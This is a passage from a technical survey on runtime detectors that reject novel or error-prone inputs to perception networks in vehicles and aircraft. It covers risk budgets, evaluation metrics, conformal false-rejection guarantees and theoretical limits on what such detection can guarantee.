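To put a number on the requirement, developers start from the harm. Suppose that a braking function faces a demand whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path. The main model overlooks the pedestrian on 1 demand in 100, and the hazard analysis allows the car to fail on 1 in 10,000. If *p* is the chance of a model error and *m* is the chance that the layer misses an error once the model has made one, the car fails with probability *pm*. The requirement is

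*m* ≤ 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01.

In a million demands the model makes 10,000 errors, and the layer may miss at most 100 of them.

The calculation does not assume that the model and the layer fail independently, because *m* is measured on the model's errors. A figure measured on inputs in general cannot replace *m*. In this example, a detector that accepts every input is right on 99% of demands but misses every error. A detector might also catch 99% of novel images but only 60% of the model's errors, and the car would then fail on 1 demand in 250, which is 40 times the target.

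The 1% allowance also has to include failures of the fallback. If braking after a rejection succeeds 99.5% of the time, detection coverage must be at least 0.99 / 0.995, or about 99.5%, which halves the permitted miss rate. If braking succeeds 99% of the time, detection coverage must be 100%.

A requirement derived in this way may be impossible to meet. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, studied a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class, and measured the overlap between its output and the correct labels. The network met an example requirement of 95% overlap only after the detector rejected 38% of the pixels, which still satisfied a second requirement to accept at least half. No threshold could achieve 98% overlap, so the remaining options were to revise the requirement, train the network further or narrow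 the ODD. These figures come from the training images, so results on new scenes would probably be worse.

### Adding use outside the design domain

The simple product leaves out inputs from beyond the ODD. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include them in a bound on unsafe outcomes. Let *p* be the model's rate of dangerous errors inside the ODD, *d* the share of those errors that the layer detects, *q* the chance that the system is being used outside the ODD, and *g* the share of such use that the layer detects. Then

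P(unsafe) ≤ *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + *q*(1 − *g*).

Their published version drops a product term, which changes the result by less than one in a million in their example. The second part of the bound counts every undetected use outside the ODD as a failure. Kläs and colleagues consider this worst case necessary because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the ODD. The novelty argument therefore enters the calculation as a number.

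In their example, a network looks for stop signs on German roads, and the chance that it overlooks a sign without a warning must not exceed 0.002. They ask for 99.99% statistical confidence, so a test on 100,000 images of stop signs may show fewer than 149 errors, rather than 200. Each further consideration changes the error rate that the model may have in testing:

| Added to the calculation | Highest permitted error rate of the model |
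|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
| Use outside the ODD on 1 occasion in 2,000 | 0.0015 |
| Detection of 30% of the model's errors | 0.0021 |
| A satellite-positioning check that the car is in Germany | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels on 1 test image in 1,000 | 0.0015 |

The 30% comes from a hypothetical test in which the detector caught 85 of 200 errors, or 42.5%. With a sample of 200, that result supports a claim of only about 30% at the required confidence. The positioning check is credited because Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all use outside the ODD occurs abroad and that the check detects 99% of it.

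Kläs and colleagues give no such credit to learned detectors of out-of-scope inputs, though they still recommend them as a last line of defence. Developers can measure how often such a detector rejects familiar images and compare it with other detectors, but without a representative sample from outside the ODD they cannot tell what share of out-of-scope inputs it catches. If the car were outside the ODD on more than 1 occasion in 500, even a perfect network could not meet the target without a check that is given credit.

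### An emergency brake as a fault tree

A miss rate says nothing about braking for no reason, or about a detector that finishes too late. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, include both in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a harmful event to the combinations of failures that cause it. In their system, the car brakes if the main model reports an obstacle or if the detector rejects the image. Two events can cause harm:

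- **The car does not brake for an obstacle.** The main model overlooks the obstacle or misses its deadline, and the detector also accepts the image or misses its own deadline.
- **The car brakes with no obstacle ahead.** The main model reports an obstacle that isn't there, or the detector rejects the image.

Adding the detector makes the first event rarer, because two components now have to fail together. It makes the second more frequent, because either component can cause it. Yuhas and Easwaran weigh a failure to brake at 3, since it can lead to a head-on collision, and needless braking at 1, since another vehicle may hit the car from behind:

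Risk = 3 × P(no braking for an obstacle) + 1 × P(needless braking).

The tests used simulated city driving with ten levels of rain, and the eight heaviest counted as novel. The main model and the detector had to take turns on one small graphics processor. At four images a second, the best design without a detector had a risk of 0.63, and the best design with one had a risk of 0.21. The reported 42.3% reduction is the difference between these two figures; relative to the original risk, the reduction is about 67%. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking. Making time for the detector required shrinking the main model's input images from 192 to 160 pixels square. No workable design was found at five images a second.

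The size of the improvement depends on how often it rains and how often there is an obstacle. Suppose instead that 1 image in 1,000 contains an obstacle and that the main model overlooks 1 obstacle in 100. A perfect detector would then prevent 1 failure in 100,000 images, which counts as 3 in 100,000 after weighting. If the detector also rejected more than 3 in 100,000 of the clear images, it would increase the total risk. The usual research threshold rejects 5% of familiar images, which is more than 1,600 times that limit.

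### Time, fallback and the frequency of rejection

The rejection layer must finish early enough for the fallback to prevent the harm. At 50 km/h a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, the interval between images in the braking experiment. If an obstacle appears just after one image, the system may need 250 milliseconds to take the next and another 250 to process it, so the car travels about 7 metres before it reacts. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 12 metres. If an obstacle appears 17 metres ahead, an accuracy test would count detecting it as a success, but the car would still hit it at about 20 km/h.

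The specification must also state what happens when the detector misses its deadline. Yuhas and Easwaran chose to take no action, which avoids needless braking but leaves the main model unguarded for that image. Treating a late result as a rejection would protect against overlooked obstacles, but delays would cause false rejections. Hodge and colleagues therefore list the main model's response time among the things a monitor should watch.

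The fallback has to work in the conditions that cause rejections. Kläs and colleagues mention a less capable algorithm with proven safety as one option, but that may not help if it uses the same fogged camera as the neural network. Handing control to a driver requires that the driver be ready to take over.

A false rejection is itself a hazard if the fallback can cause harm. Suppose the hazard analysis allows one rear-end collision from needless braking in 100,000 hours, and one needless stop in 1,000 causes such a collision. The car can then be allowed at most one needless stop every 100 hours. If it processes four images a second and every rejection triggers the brakes, that limit is one false rejection in 1.44 million images.

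Developers could instead brake only after three rejections in a row. If false rejections occurred independently in 1 image in 100, three in a row would occur about once in a million. But consecutive images are similar, so a detector that wrongly rejects one is likely to reject the next, and the benefit would be smaller. Waiting for two more images also adds half a second, in which the car travels another 7 metres.

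## How well do detectors perform when measured against model errors?

In a labelled test, the main model is right or wrong about each input, and the detector accepts or rejects it. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, named three of the four possible outcomes:

| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
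| Model is right | Availability cost | Useful output |

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are each a share of all test inputs. If a model is wrong on 20 of 100 inputs, and the detector rejects 15 of those along with 8 that the model got right, the safety gain is 0.15, the residual hazard 0.05 and the availability cost 0.08. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the detection coverage, here 75%. Dividing the availability cost by the share of correct answers gives the false rejection rate, here 10%.

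This way of counting assumes that all errors are equally dangerous and that a false rejection never causes harm. Guerin and colleagues also give a general definition without those assumptions. It compares how safe the whole system is, and how much of its task it completes, with and without the detector.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simple count for their three runway detectors. They further trained YOLOv5-n, a small pretrained object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. They kept all images of a runway in the same set, because these images are so alike that splitting them would have inflated the validation results. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways.

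An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Most applications require only 50%. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, or about 447, by the stricter standard.

The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the average safety gain that rejecting the same number of images at random would produce.

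| Detectors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Box abstraction | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Cone and image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| Cone and box abstraction | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
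| Image properties and box abstraction | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together the detectors caught about 215 errors, missed 232 and discarded 688 correct answers. The residual hazard fell by almost half, but mostly because the detectors rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 182 errors.

Only box abstraction did clearly better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The landing cone beat chance by about ten images and the image properties did so by about five, differences small enough that they could easily be luck. Dario and colleagues argue that the detectors complement each other because combining them gains nearly as much as the sum of their separate gains. This evidence is weak, because detectors that rejected images at random would also catch partly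 different errors.

The count somewhat overstates the landing cone's availability cost because it includes rejections that the specification requires. The test set included images from outside the cone, which the layer must reject even when the box is correct. An aircraft on a normal approach would probably be outside the cone less often than the test images were, so the cost in service should be lower.

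### Fog, blur and noise

For a second test, Dario and colleagues altered every test image in 15 ways, using five kinds of corruption at three strengths. They had set the detectors' limits on ordinary training images, so they had not tuned them to these corruptions. The landing cone played no part because it does not use the image. Four of the 15 results show the range:

| Corruption | Model's error rate | Image properties: safety gain / residual hazard / availability cost | Box abstraction: safety gain / residual hazard / availability cost |
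|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.153 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.192 / 0.076 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.326 / 0.108 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 / 0.000 / 0.579 | 0.094 / 0.327 / 0.116 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |

The image-property detector left no residual hazard in six of the 15 cases. In five of them, its safety gain and availability cost add up to 1, which means it rejected every image. In the sixth, light noise, it rejected 99.8%. A detector that always rejects would also leave no residual hazard. Rejecting everything is sensible in heavy noise, when the network is wrong on 82% of images, but harder to defend in light noise, when the network is right on 68%.

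In the other nine cases, the detector caught about as many errors as rejecting the same number of images at random would have. In light fog, for example, it rejected 40% of the images and caught 37% of the errors. Brightness and edge detail can reveal fog, but not which foggy images the network will get wrong. The detector is therefore useful only for separating corrupted images from clear ones, and how much that helps depends on how common fog is and how badly it affects the network. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate on corrupted images because they expect such conditions to be rare.

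Box abstraction did worst in heavy noise, where it caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness on corrupted images to its reliance on the network, which the corruption also disturbs. Another reason may be that it cannot flag missed runways.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the levels of availability they measured "remain insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems". They regard false rejections as a major unsolved problem for all three kinds of detector.

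### Counting accidents instead of images

Guerin and colleagues tested an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its object detector finds someone in the danger zone. It also brakes if the image has too little contrast or if boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the same runs in two ways:

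| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When scored image by image, the detector caught three-quarters of the errors and rarely interfered. But it prevented only half of the accidents in the simulation, where the car hit the pedestrian in about eight of the 53 runs without the detector. It also reduced driving time by 80%, because a single false rejection stops the car. The simulation overstates how many accidents the detector would prevent, because the simulated car stops instantly. It also overstates the lost driving time, because the car never sets off again after braking.

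False rejections can also reduce safety directly. In another of their tests, a drone that has lost its position must land in a city. A neural network proposes landing zones, and a detector re-examines each one in finer detail and rejects any that seem to contain a road or building. If no zone remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The detector removed about 80% of the hazard when each zone was scored separately, but only about a third when the score was based on where the drone came down, because it sometimes rejected the only safe zone.

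Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating detectors within the complete system, for example by replaying the same simulated scenes with and without the detector.

### Choosing test data for the unknown

Every test of this kind depends on which difficult inputs someone chooses. The simplest choice is to set aside part of an ordinary dataset, which adds no new conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) does this with BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. Its detector predicts errors from weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as blur. The detector learns rules that people can read, so developers can also use them to write the ODD. The paper compares it with other learned detectors and with random guessing.

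Their detector had an availability cost of only 0.014, but its safety gain was 0.018 and its residual hazard 0.397, so it caught about 4% of the errors. This residual hazard means that undetected errors remained in about four images out of ten, which does not support their suggestion that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the conditions in which the network was unreliable. When they counted only failures to detect a stopped car ahead, their detector caught none. A neural network used as a detector caught about 85% of these failures, but it did so by rejecting 77% of all images.

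These comparisons are rough. There were only about a dozen failures to see a stopped car. The safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same error rate for every detector, but when all kinds of error are counted, the sum varies from 0.396 to 0.475.

Another option is to leave some classes out of training and use them as the unknown inputs. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues did this in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, using tabular data instead of images. They left three kinds of attack out of the training data for a network-attack classifier. A detector that checked both inputs and output probabilities reduced errors from 12.3% of all cases to 2.3%, but rejected 24% of cases. The classifier had misclassified about 41% of the rejected cases, compared with the 12% expected from random rejection.

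On records of air and oil leaks in a control system, with the oil leaks held back, the best detector reduced errors from 12.6% to 0.13%, and over 99% of its rejections were justified. This detector was a two-class classifier that separated known inputs from unknown ones, which normally requires examples of both. If its examples of unknown inputs included oil leaks, the result is little evidence of how well it would detect failures that nobody has foreseen.

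Zoppi and colleagues also show that a threshold that works on one dataset may not work on another. They set one type of classifier to reject any answer with a probability below 0.8. It rejected 62% of the network-attack cases but only 6% of the leak cases.

A third option is to use data that other people collected for their own purposes. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, on four driving datasets. They scored each pixel by its Mahalanobis distance. Rejecting high-scoring pixels greatly reduced the error among the rest, even on datasets the networks had not trained on. This is better evidence than artificial fog, because nobody designed the differences between the datasets to suit a detector. But the datasets have different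 object definitions and labels, and Henriksson reports that this strongly affected the results. Some apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about labels.

None of these methods produces a random sample of the situations a vehicle will meet. Hodge and colleagues add that some are too expensive or dangerous to record.

### Why the usual research scores are not enough

Most research on novelty detection reports the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel inputs a detector rejects against the share of familiar inputs it rejects, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

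A detector's performance depends heavily on the kind of novelty in the test. Azeem and colleagues compared 19 detectors on a network that reads handwritten digits. GradNorm had the highest AUROC on noisy images, 0.89, but scored 0 on images with inverted colours, meaning it rated every inverted image as more familiar than every ordinary one. The Mahalanobis detector scored 1.00 on inverted images and 0.66 on noisy ones. No detector scored above 0.64 on images with increased contrast. An average over these tests would depend mostly on how many tests of each kind the researchers included.

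The AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use in a vehicle, including those that reject half of all familiar images. If a car can tolerate only one false rejection per million familiar images, it needs a threshold at the extreme end of the curve, where a test with 10,000 such images provides almost no information.

Another common score, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, does use a single threshold. Researchers choose the threshold at which the detector rejects 95% of the novel test inputs and report the share of familiar inputs that it also rejects. (Some papers reverse the roles of novel and familiar inputs.) Before deployment, a developer does not have the novel inputs that the system will meet, and a threshold chosen on test inputs may reject far fewer than 95% of them. Like the AUROC, this score measures how well a detector identifies novel inputs, not model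 errors.

### When novel inputs are rare

Both scores also ignore how often novelty occurs. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector rejects 95% of novel inputs and 5% of normal ones. Ten million inputs would divide as follows:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Normal | 499,950 | 9,499,050 | 9,999,000 |
| All | 500,900 | 9,499,100 | 10,000,000 |

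Only 950 of the 500,900 rejections are correct, or about 1 in 527. In a research test with equal numbers of novel and normal inputs, 95% of the same detector's rejections would be correct.

By research standards, this detector is excellent. Its AUROC is 0.99 if the scores of novel and normal inputs follow bell curves of equal width. It also does its job of reducing the share of novel inputs, from 1 in 10,000 before screening to 1 in 190,000 among the inputs it accepts. But on average, 526 of every 527 inputs it rejects are normal. For even half of its rejected inputs to be novel, it would have to reject no more than about 1 normal input in 10,500 while still catching 95% of the novel ones.

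Novel inputs are not always the inputs the model gets wrong, and vice versa, so a complete calculation would use the rate of dangerous errors instead of the rate of novel inputs. If the model makes a dangerous error on 1 input in 10,000, and the detector rejects 95% of those errors and 5% of correct answers, the figures are the same as in the calculation for novelty.

### Risk and acceptance rate

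Earlier work by Henriksson at Chalmers University of Technology offered a way to connect test results with safety requirements. He and his colleagues had found that as the main model trained, a detector's AUROC rose with the model's accuracy, then fell quickly once the model began to overfit, or memorise its training examples. The score therefore depends partly on the main model.

His alternative is a curve that shows, for each threshold, the acceptance rate and the risk, which is the error among the accepted outputs. For a network that labels pixels, the risk is 1 minus the overlap between its output and the correct labels. The developer takes the highest tolerable risk from a hazard analysis and reads off the curve how much output the system must reject to reach it. In the earlier example, reducing the risk to 0.05 meant rejecting 38% of the pixels.

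In an early version of the comparison, Henriksson and his colleagues measured how many inputs each system had to reject to regain the accuracy that its main model had on familiar data. This target was misleading because more accurate models had more accuracy to regain, so they had to reject more inputs and looked worse. The group later set the same target accuracy for every model.

The runway results can be converted into the same terms. The acceptance rate is 1 minus the sum of the safety gain and the availability cost, and the risk is the residual hazard divided by the acceptance rate. With all three detectors in use, the system accepted 59% of the images and the risk was 17.7%, compared with 20.2% when it accepted every image. The residual hazard fell by almost half, which makes the same detectors look much more effective. Random rejection also reduces the residual hazard but on average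 leaves the risk unchanged, so the risk is a better test of whether a detector can recognise errors, although the residual hazard better indicates how many errors reach the rest of the system.

Guerin and colleagues criticise measures of this kind because they cannot represent the harm a false rejection may cause, as when the drone loses its only safe landing place. These measures also leave out time. One of Henriksson's sample requirements applies to ten-frame sequences from a camera that takes ten frames a second. In 99% of these sequences, no more than two frames may have an overlap below 80%. This is closer to what a braking system needs than an average over separate images, but he could not test it because the dataset lacked labelled frames at a high enough rate.

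## What can be proved or statistically guaranteed about a detector?

When developers call a detector "verified" or "guaranteed", they may be making any of three claims. An implementation claim concerns the program, a mathematical claim concerns the score, and a safety claim concerns harm in the complete system. Each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example for a box detector | What can support it |
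|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The program accepts a feature vector exactly when every value is within the stored limits | Code review, tests of the program, formal proof |
| Mathematical | The box contains every vector used to build it | Proof about the method, or calibration on held-out images |
| Safety | The layer misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous model errors | Tests on representative errors, with a hazard analysis |

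Engineers can prove that a mobile robot's program correctly compares its braking distance with the distance to an obstacle. They can connect this proof to safety because, by the laws of physics, a robot with enough room to stop will not hit a stationary obstacle, provided that its laser and brakes work. No such law connects a Mahalanobis score to a misplaced runway bounding box. A good statistical property does not establish that connection either. Cheng and colleagues make this point about calibration error, the difference between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. A network that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but it is wrong on 30% of inputs.

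Claims about a detector's implementation are the easiest to prove, but the proof must account for details such as rounding. In the earlier two-feature example, the lowest training value of the first feature was 0.30. If the program stores its limits in a 16-bit number format, 0.30 becomes about 0.30005, and the detector rejects the training vector that set the limit. Rounding every limit outwards prevents this. Engineers can sometimes prove a bound on running time too. Cheng and colleagues store the on-off patterns of neurons in a binary decision diagram, a graph that the program follows one neuron at a time, so the time for a check grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. However, a correct program will still accept a dangerous input that falls inside the box.

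### The conformal guarantee on false rejections

Conformal methods turn any detector's score into a p-value with a known error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the standard version. Developers first train the detector, then score *n* further familiar images, called the calibration set. For a new image *x*, with higher scores meaning less familiar,

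*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *S*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1).

The detector rejects the image if *p*(*x*) is at most *α*, the false rejection rate that the developers will tolerate.

The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 images is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. Its p-value is its place, counted from the highest score, divided by *n* + 1. The chance of a false rejection is therefore

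P(*p* ≤ *α*) = ⌊*α*(*n* + 1)⌋ / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds. The argument needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the score distribution.

With *n* = 999 and *α* = 0.05, the detector rejects an image if at most 49 calibration scores are at least as high as its own, because its p-value is then at most (1 + 49) / 1,000 = 0.05. The detector therefore rejects an image with 12 such scores (p = 0.013) and accepts one with 80 (p = 0.081). The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so with any lower *α* the detector would never reject an image. The car that is allowed only one false rejection in 1.44 million images would need at least 1,439,999 calibration images.

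The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, but they have only one. With 999 images, the actual false rejection rate will be between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than 5%, the developers would have to set the threshold at the 39th-highest calibration score instead of the 50th. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance at every threshold at once.

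They also show that pooling p-values can cause too many false alarms, because all of the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, can check whether a batch of images contains anything unfamiliar. With a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, the test gives false alarms 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for data from a vehicle. Calibration images from summer are not exchangeable with images from winter, and a thousand consecutive video frames provide much less information than a thousand separate scenes. As *ConfHit* (2026) notes, researchers have extended conformal p-values to cases where the mix of inputs shifts. These extensions give more weight to the kinds of calibration images that have become more common, so developers must know or estimate how the mix has changed.

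### Why the guarantee does not cover misses

The derivation uses only familiar images, so it does not limit how often the detector accepts novel ones. A detector that ignored the image and drew its score at random would satisfy the guarantee at a 5% false-alarm rate, yet it would miss 95% of novel images.

A learned score can detect even fewer novel inputs than a random one. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) discusses density models that are trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles but assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. A conformal threshold on these likelihoods would still limit false rejections, but the detector would probably reject house numbers less often than familiar photographs. *Principled OOD Detection via Multiple Testing*, which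 uses conformal p-values to combine several scores, accordingly states its guarantee as a limit on wrongly rejecting familiar inputs.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator. Five autoencoders reconstruct each new state of the simulated world, given the previous state. The detector rejects the step if all five reconstruction errors reach a threshold. The paper states that this threshold guarantees detection of a share 1 − *δ* of novel steps, but it gives no proof and sets the threshold using only errors from the training environment.

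With *δ* = 0.05, the published procedure sets the threshold so that only 5% of the training errors fall below it. With one autoencoder, the detector would therefore reject about 95% of familiar steps. It would reject at least as large a share of novel steps if their errors were generally no smaller than the familiar ones, but a guarantee on misses would have to prove that condition. Using five autoencoders reduces false rejections but can also reduce detection. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false rejection rate. In four simulated control tasks, their detector had an overall AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, which is useful experimental evidence but not a guarantee.

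### No detector works against every kind of novelty

Zhang and colleagues proved that some misses are unavoidable. They treat detection as a test of whether a single input came from the familiar distribution *P*. For any score, there is a different distribution *Q* whose inputs the detector rejects exactly as often as familiar ones, whatever the threshold. This holds even if the developer knows *P* perfectly. The proof assumes only that different inputs can share a score and that such scores have nonzero probability. *Q* produces every score as often as *P* does but changes which inputs produce it.

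The two-feature Mahalanobis example shows how this can happen. The vectors (2, 2) and (−2, −2) have the same score because they lie equally far from the mean in opposite directions. Suppose conditions change so that every vector with a negative first value is replaced by its opposite. Half of the feature space is now empty, but the scores have the same distribution as before, so the detector misses the change. A monitor that kept a long record of the vectors could detect that negative first values had stopped arriving, but a detector that must decide about each image separately has no such record to use.

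This theorem shows that for every detector there is some distribution it cannot detect, so any claim about misses must name the kinds of novelty it covers. Detection can still be useful in practice, because the theorem does not show that a vehicle will encounter such a distribution or that the distribution would be dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also show that no test can separate novel inputs from familiar ones without error if the two can look exactly alike. If no novel input can look exactly like a familiar one, and the developer knows the exact density of familiar inputs, a density test is perfect, because novel inputs have a density of zero. They think photographs and house numbers do not overlap in this way, and blame the detectors' failure on errors in the learned densities. A proof about an ideal density therefore may not hold for the network that estimates it.

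### Whether detection can be learned from familiar data

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when more data solves the problem. They call detection learnable if an algorithm that sees only familiar examples approaches the best detector in its class as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration, and for any share of novel inputs.

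If every possible pair of familiar and novel input distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any class of detectors that can both accept and reject, because the two distributions can overlap. For example, an image of light fog could be either familiar or novel. The best detector accepts it when novel inputs are rare and rejects it when they are common. How common novel inputs will be and where they overlap with familiar ones can't be learned from the training data, so neither accepting nor rejecting the image is close to the best choice in all cases.

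Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result under three assumptions:

- For each input, the class contains some detector that rejects it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs its detectors can sort in every possible way.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a detector in the class can accept.

A detector that generalises must accept some inputs that lie between its training examples, and a novel distribution may lie there too. Networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension, so this result applies to them.

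When familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that offers little practical reassurance. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of its 3,072 values, can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms, and learning requires the class of candidate detectors to contain almost every possible way of dividing those images into familiar and novel.

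Measuring success by the AUROC instead does not avoid the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for that measure in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in all situations.

### What changes when novelty is restricted

More can be proved about a detector if developers can justify assumptions about novel inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of success. The weaker kind requires only that some algorithm eventually finds a good detector, though the number of examples it needs can't be known beforehand. In the stronger kind, the same number of examples is enough for every case under consideration.

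| Assumption | Weaker success | Stronger success |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than *τ* separates them | Yes | Yes, if the size of the familiar region has a known limit |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
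| As above, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a known size limit |

The result in the first row disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The result in the second row uses a simple algorithm that accepts an input only if it lies within *τ* of a training example. Every novel input is farther away than that, so the detector never misses one. It also rejects familiar inputs in regions that the examples do not yet cover, but these rejections become rarer as examples accumulate.

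The number of examples needed can be enormous. Suppose each feature of a familiar input can take any value from 0 to 1, *τ* is 0.1, and distance means the largest difference in any one feature. Each example then covers a range of 0.2 in every feature. Five well-placed examples cover one feature, but ten features need at least 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. Covering the 1,024 features of a larger network is infeasible unless its feature vectors occupy a much smaller region.

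The gap is also hard to justify for a vehicle. Fog thickens gradually, and images just inside and just outside the ODD can be almost identical, whereas house numbers may be well separated from photographs of animals. Fang and colleagues (2022) say that detection may not be learnable when novel inputs closely resemble familiar ones. Even a wide gap would not help with the model's errors on familiar inputs, such as the taxiway image.

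### Certificates for particular detectors

The containment guarantee for a box covers only the vectors used to build it, but the ranking argument behind conformal methods gives a weaker version for new images. Suppose that developers build one box with *d* features from *n* correctly classified images of one class, which they kept out of the network's training. A new image of the same kind falls outside the box only if it has the highest or lowest value of some feature among all *n* + 1 images. For each feature the chance is at most 2 / (*n* + 1), so the false rejection rate is at most

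2*d* / (*n* + 1).

With 1,024 features, the bound is about 2% for 100,000 images but 41% for 5,000 images, which is too weak to be useful. Boxes built from the network's own training images do not have this guarantee, because a network may respond differently to images it was trained on.

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2022) try to bound a detector's error rate on unfamiliar inputs directly. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the error rate is at most *ε* with confidence 1 − *δ*. Their detector checks whether an autoencoder's code for an image falls within certain limits. They sample codes from a probability distribution, count how many violate the limits and calculate *ε* from that count. They then check the bound on images from the CARLA driving simulator. The bound applies to real novel images only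 if their codes follow the sampled distribution, and a simulator can test this only for conditions that someone anticipated.

Another type of certificate proves that a classifier's confidence on a given novel image stays below a stated level even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to, say, one hundredth of the brightness range. The proof uses the ranges of each neuron's inputs to bound its output. For example, if one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second must produce a value between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every neuron gives an upper limit on the final confidence.

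These limits become loose in deep networks because the calculation ignores how values depend on each other. Subtracting a number from itself always gives 0, but if the number lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width grows from layer to layer, so early certified classifiers had to be shallow. One reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used more memory than ResNet-50, a common deep network. A later design recovers the accuracy by pairing an ordinary classifier with a small certified network that separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

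Developers can compute such a certificate for any image they have, including images from datasets not used in training. However, a certificate for a picture of random noise covers only images very close to it, so it does not cover a snowy runway. *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* addresses larger and more realistic changes with Vood, a framework that gives robustness guarantees for detectors when an image is rotated or its lighting changes. Rotation matters for aircraft because the runway tilts in the image as the aircraft rolls. Someone must still supply the image and decide whether the detector should reject it.

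### How many tests a miss rate requires

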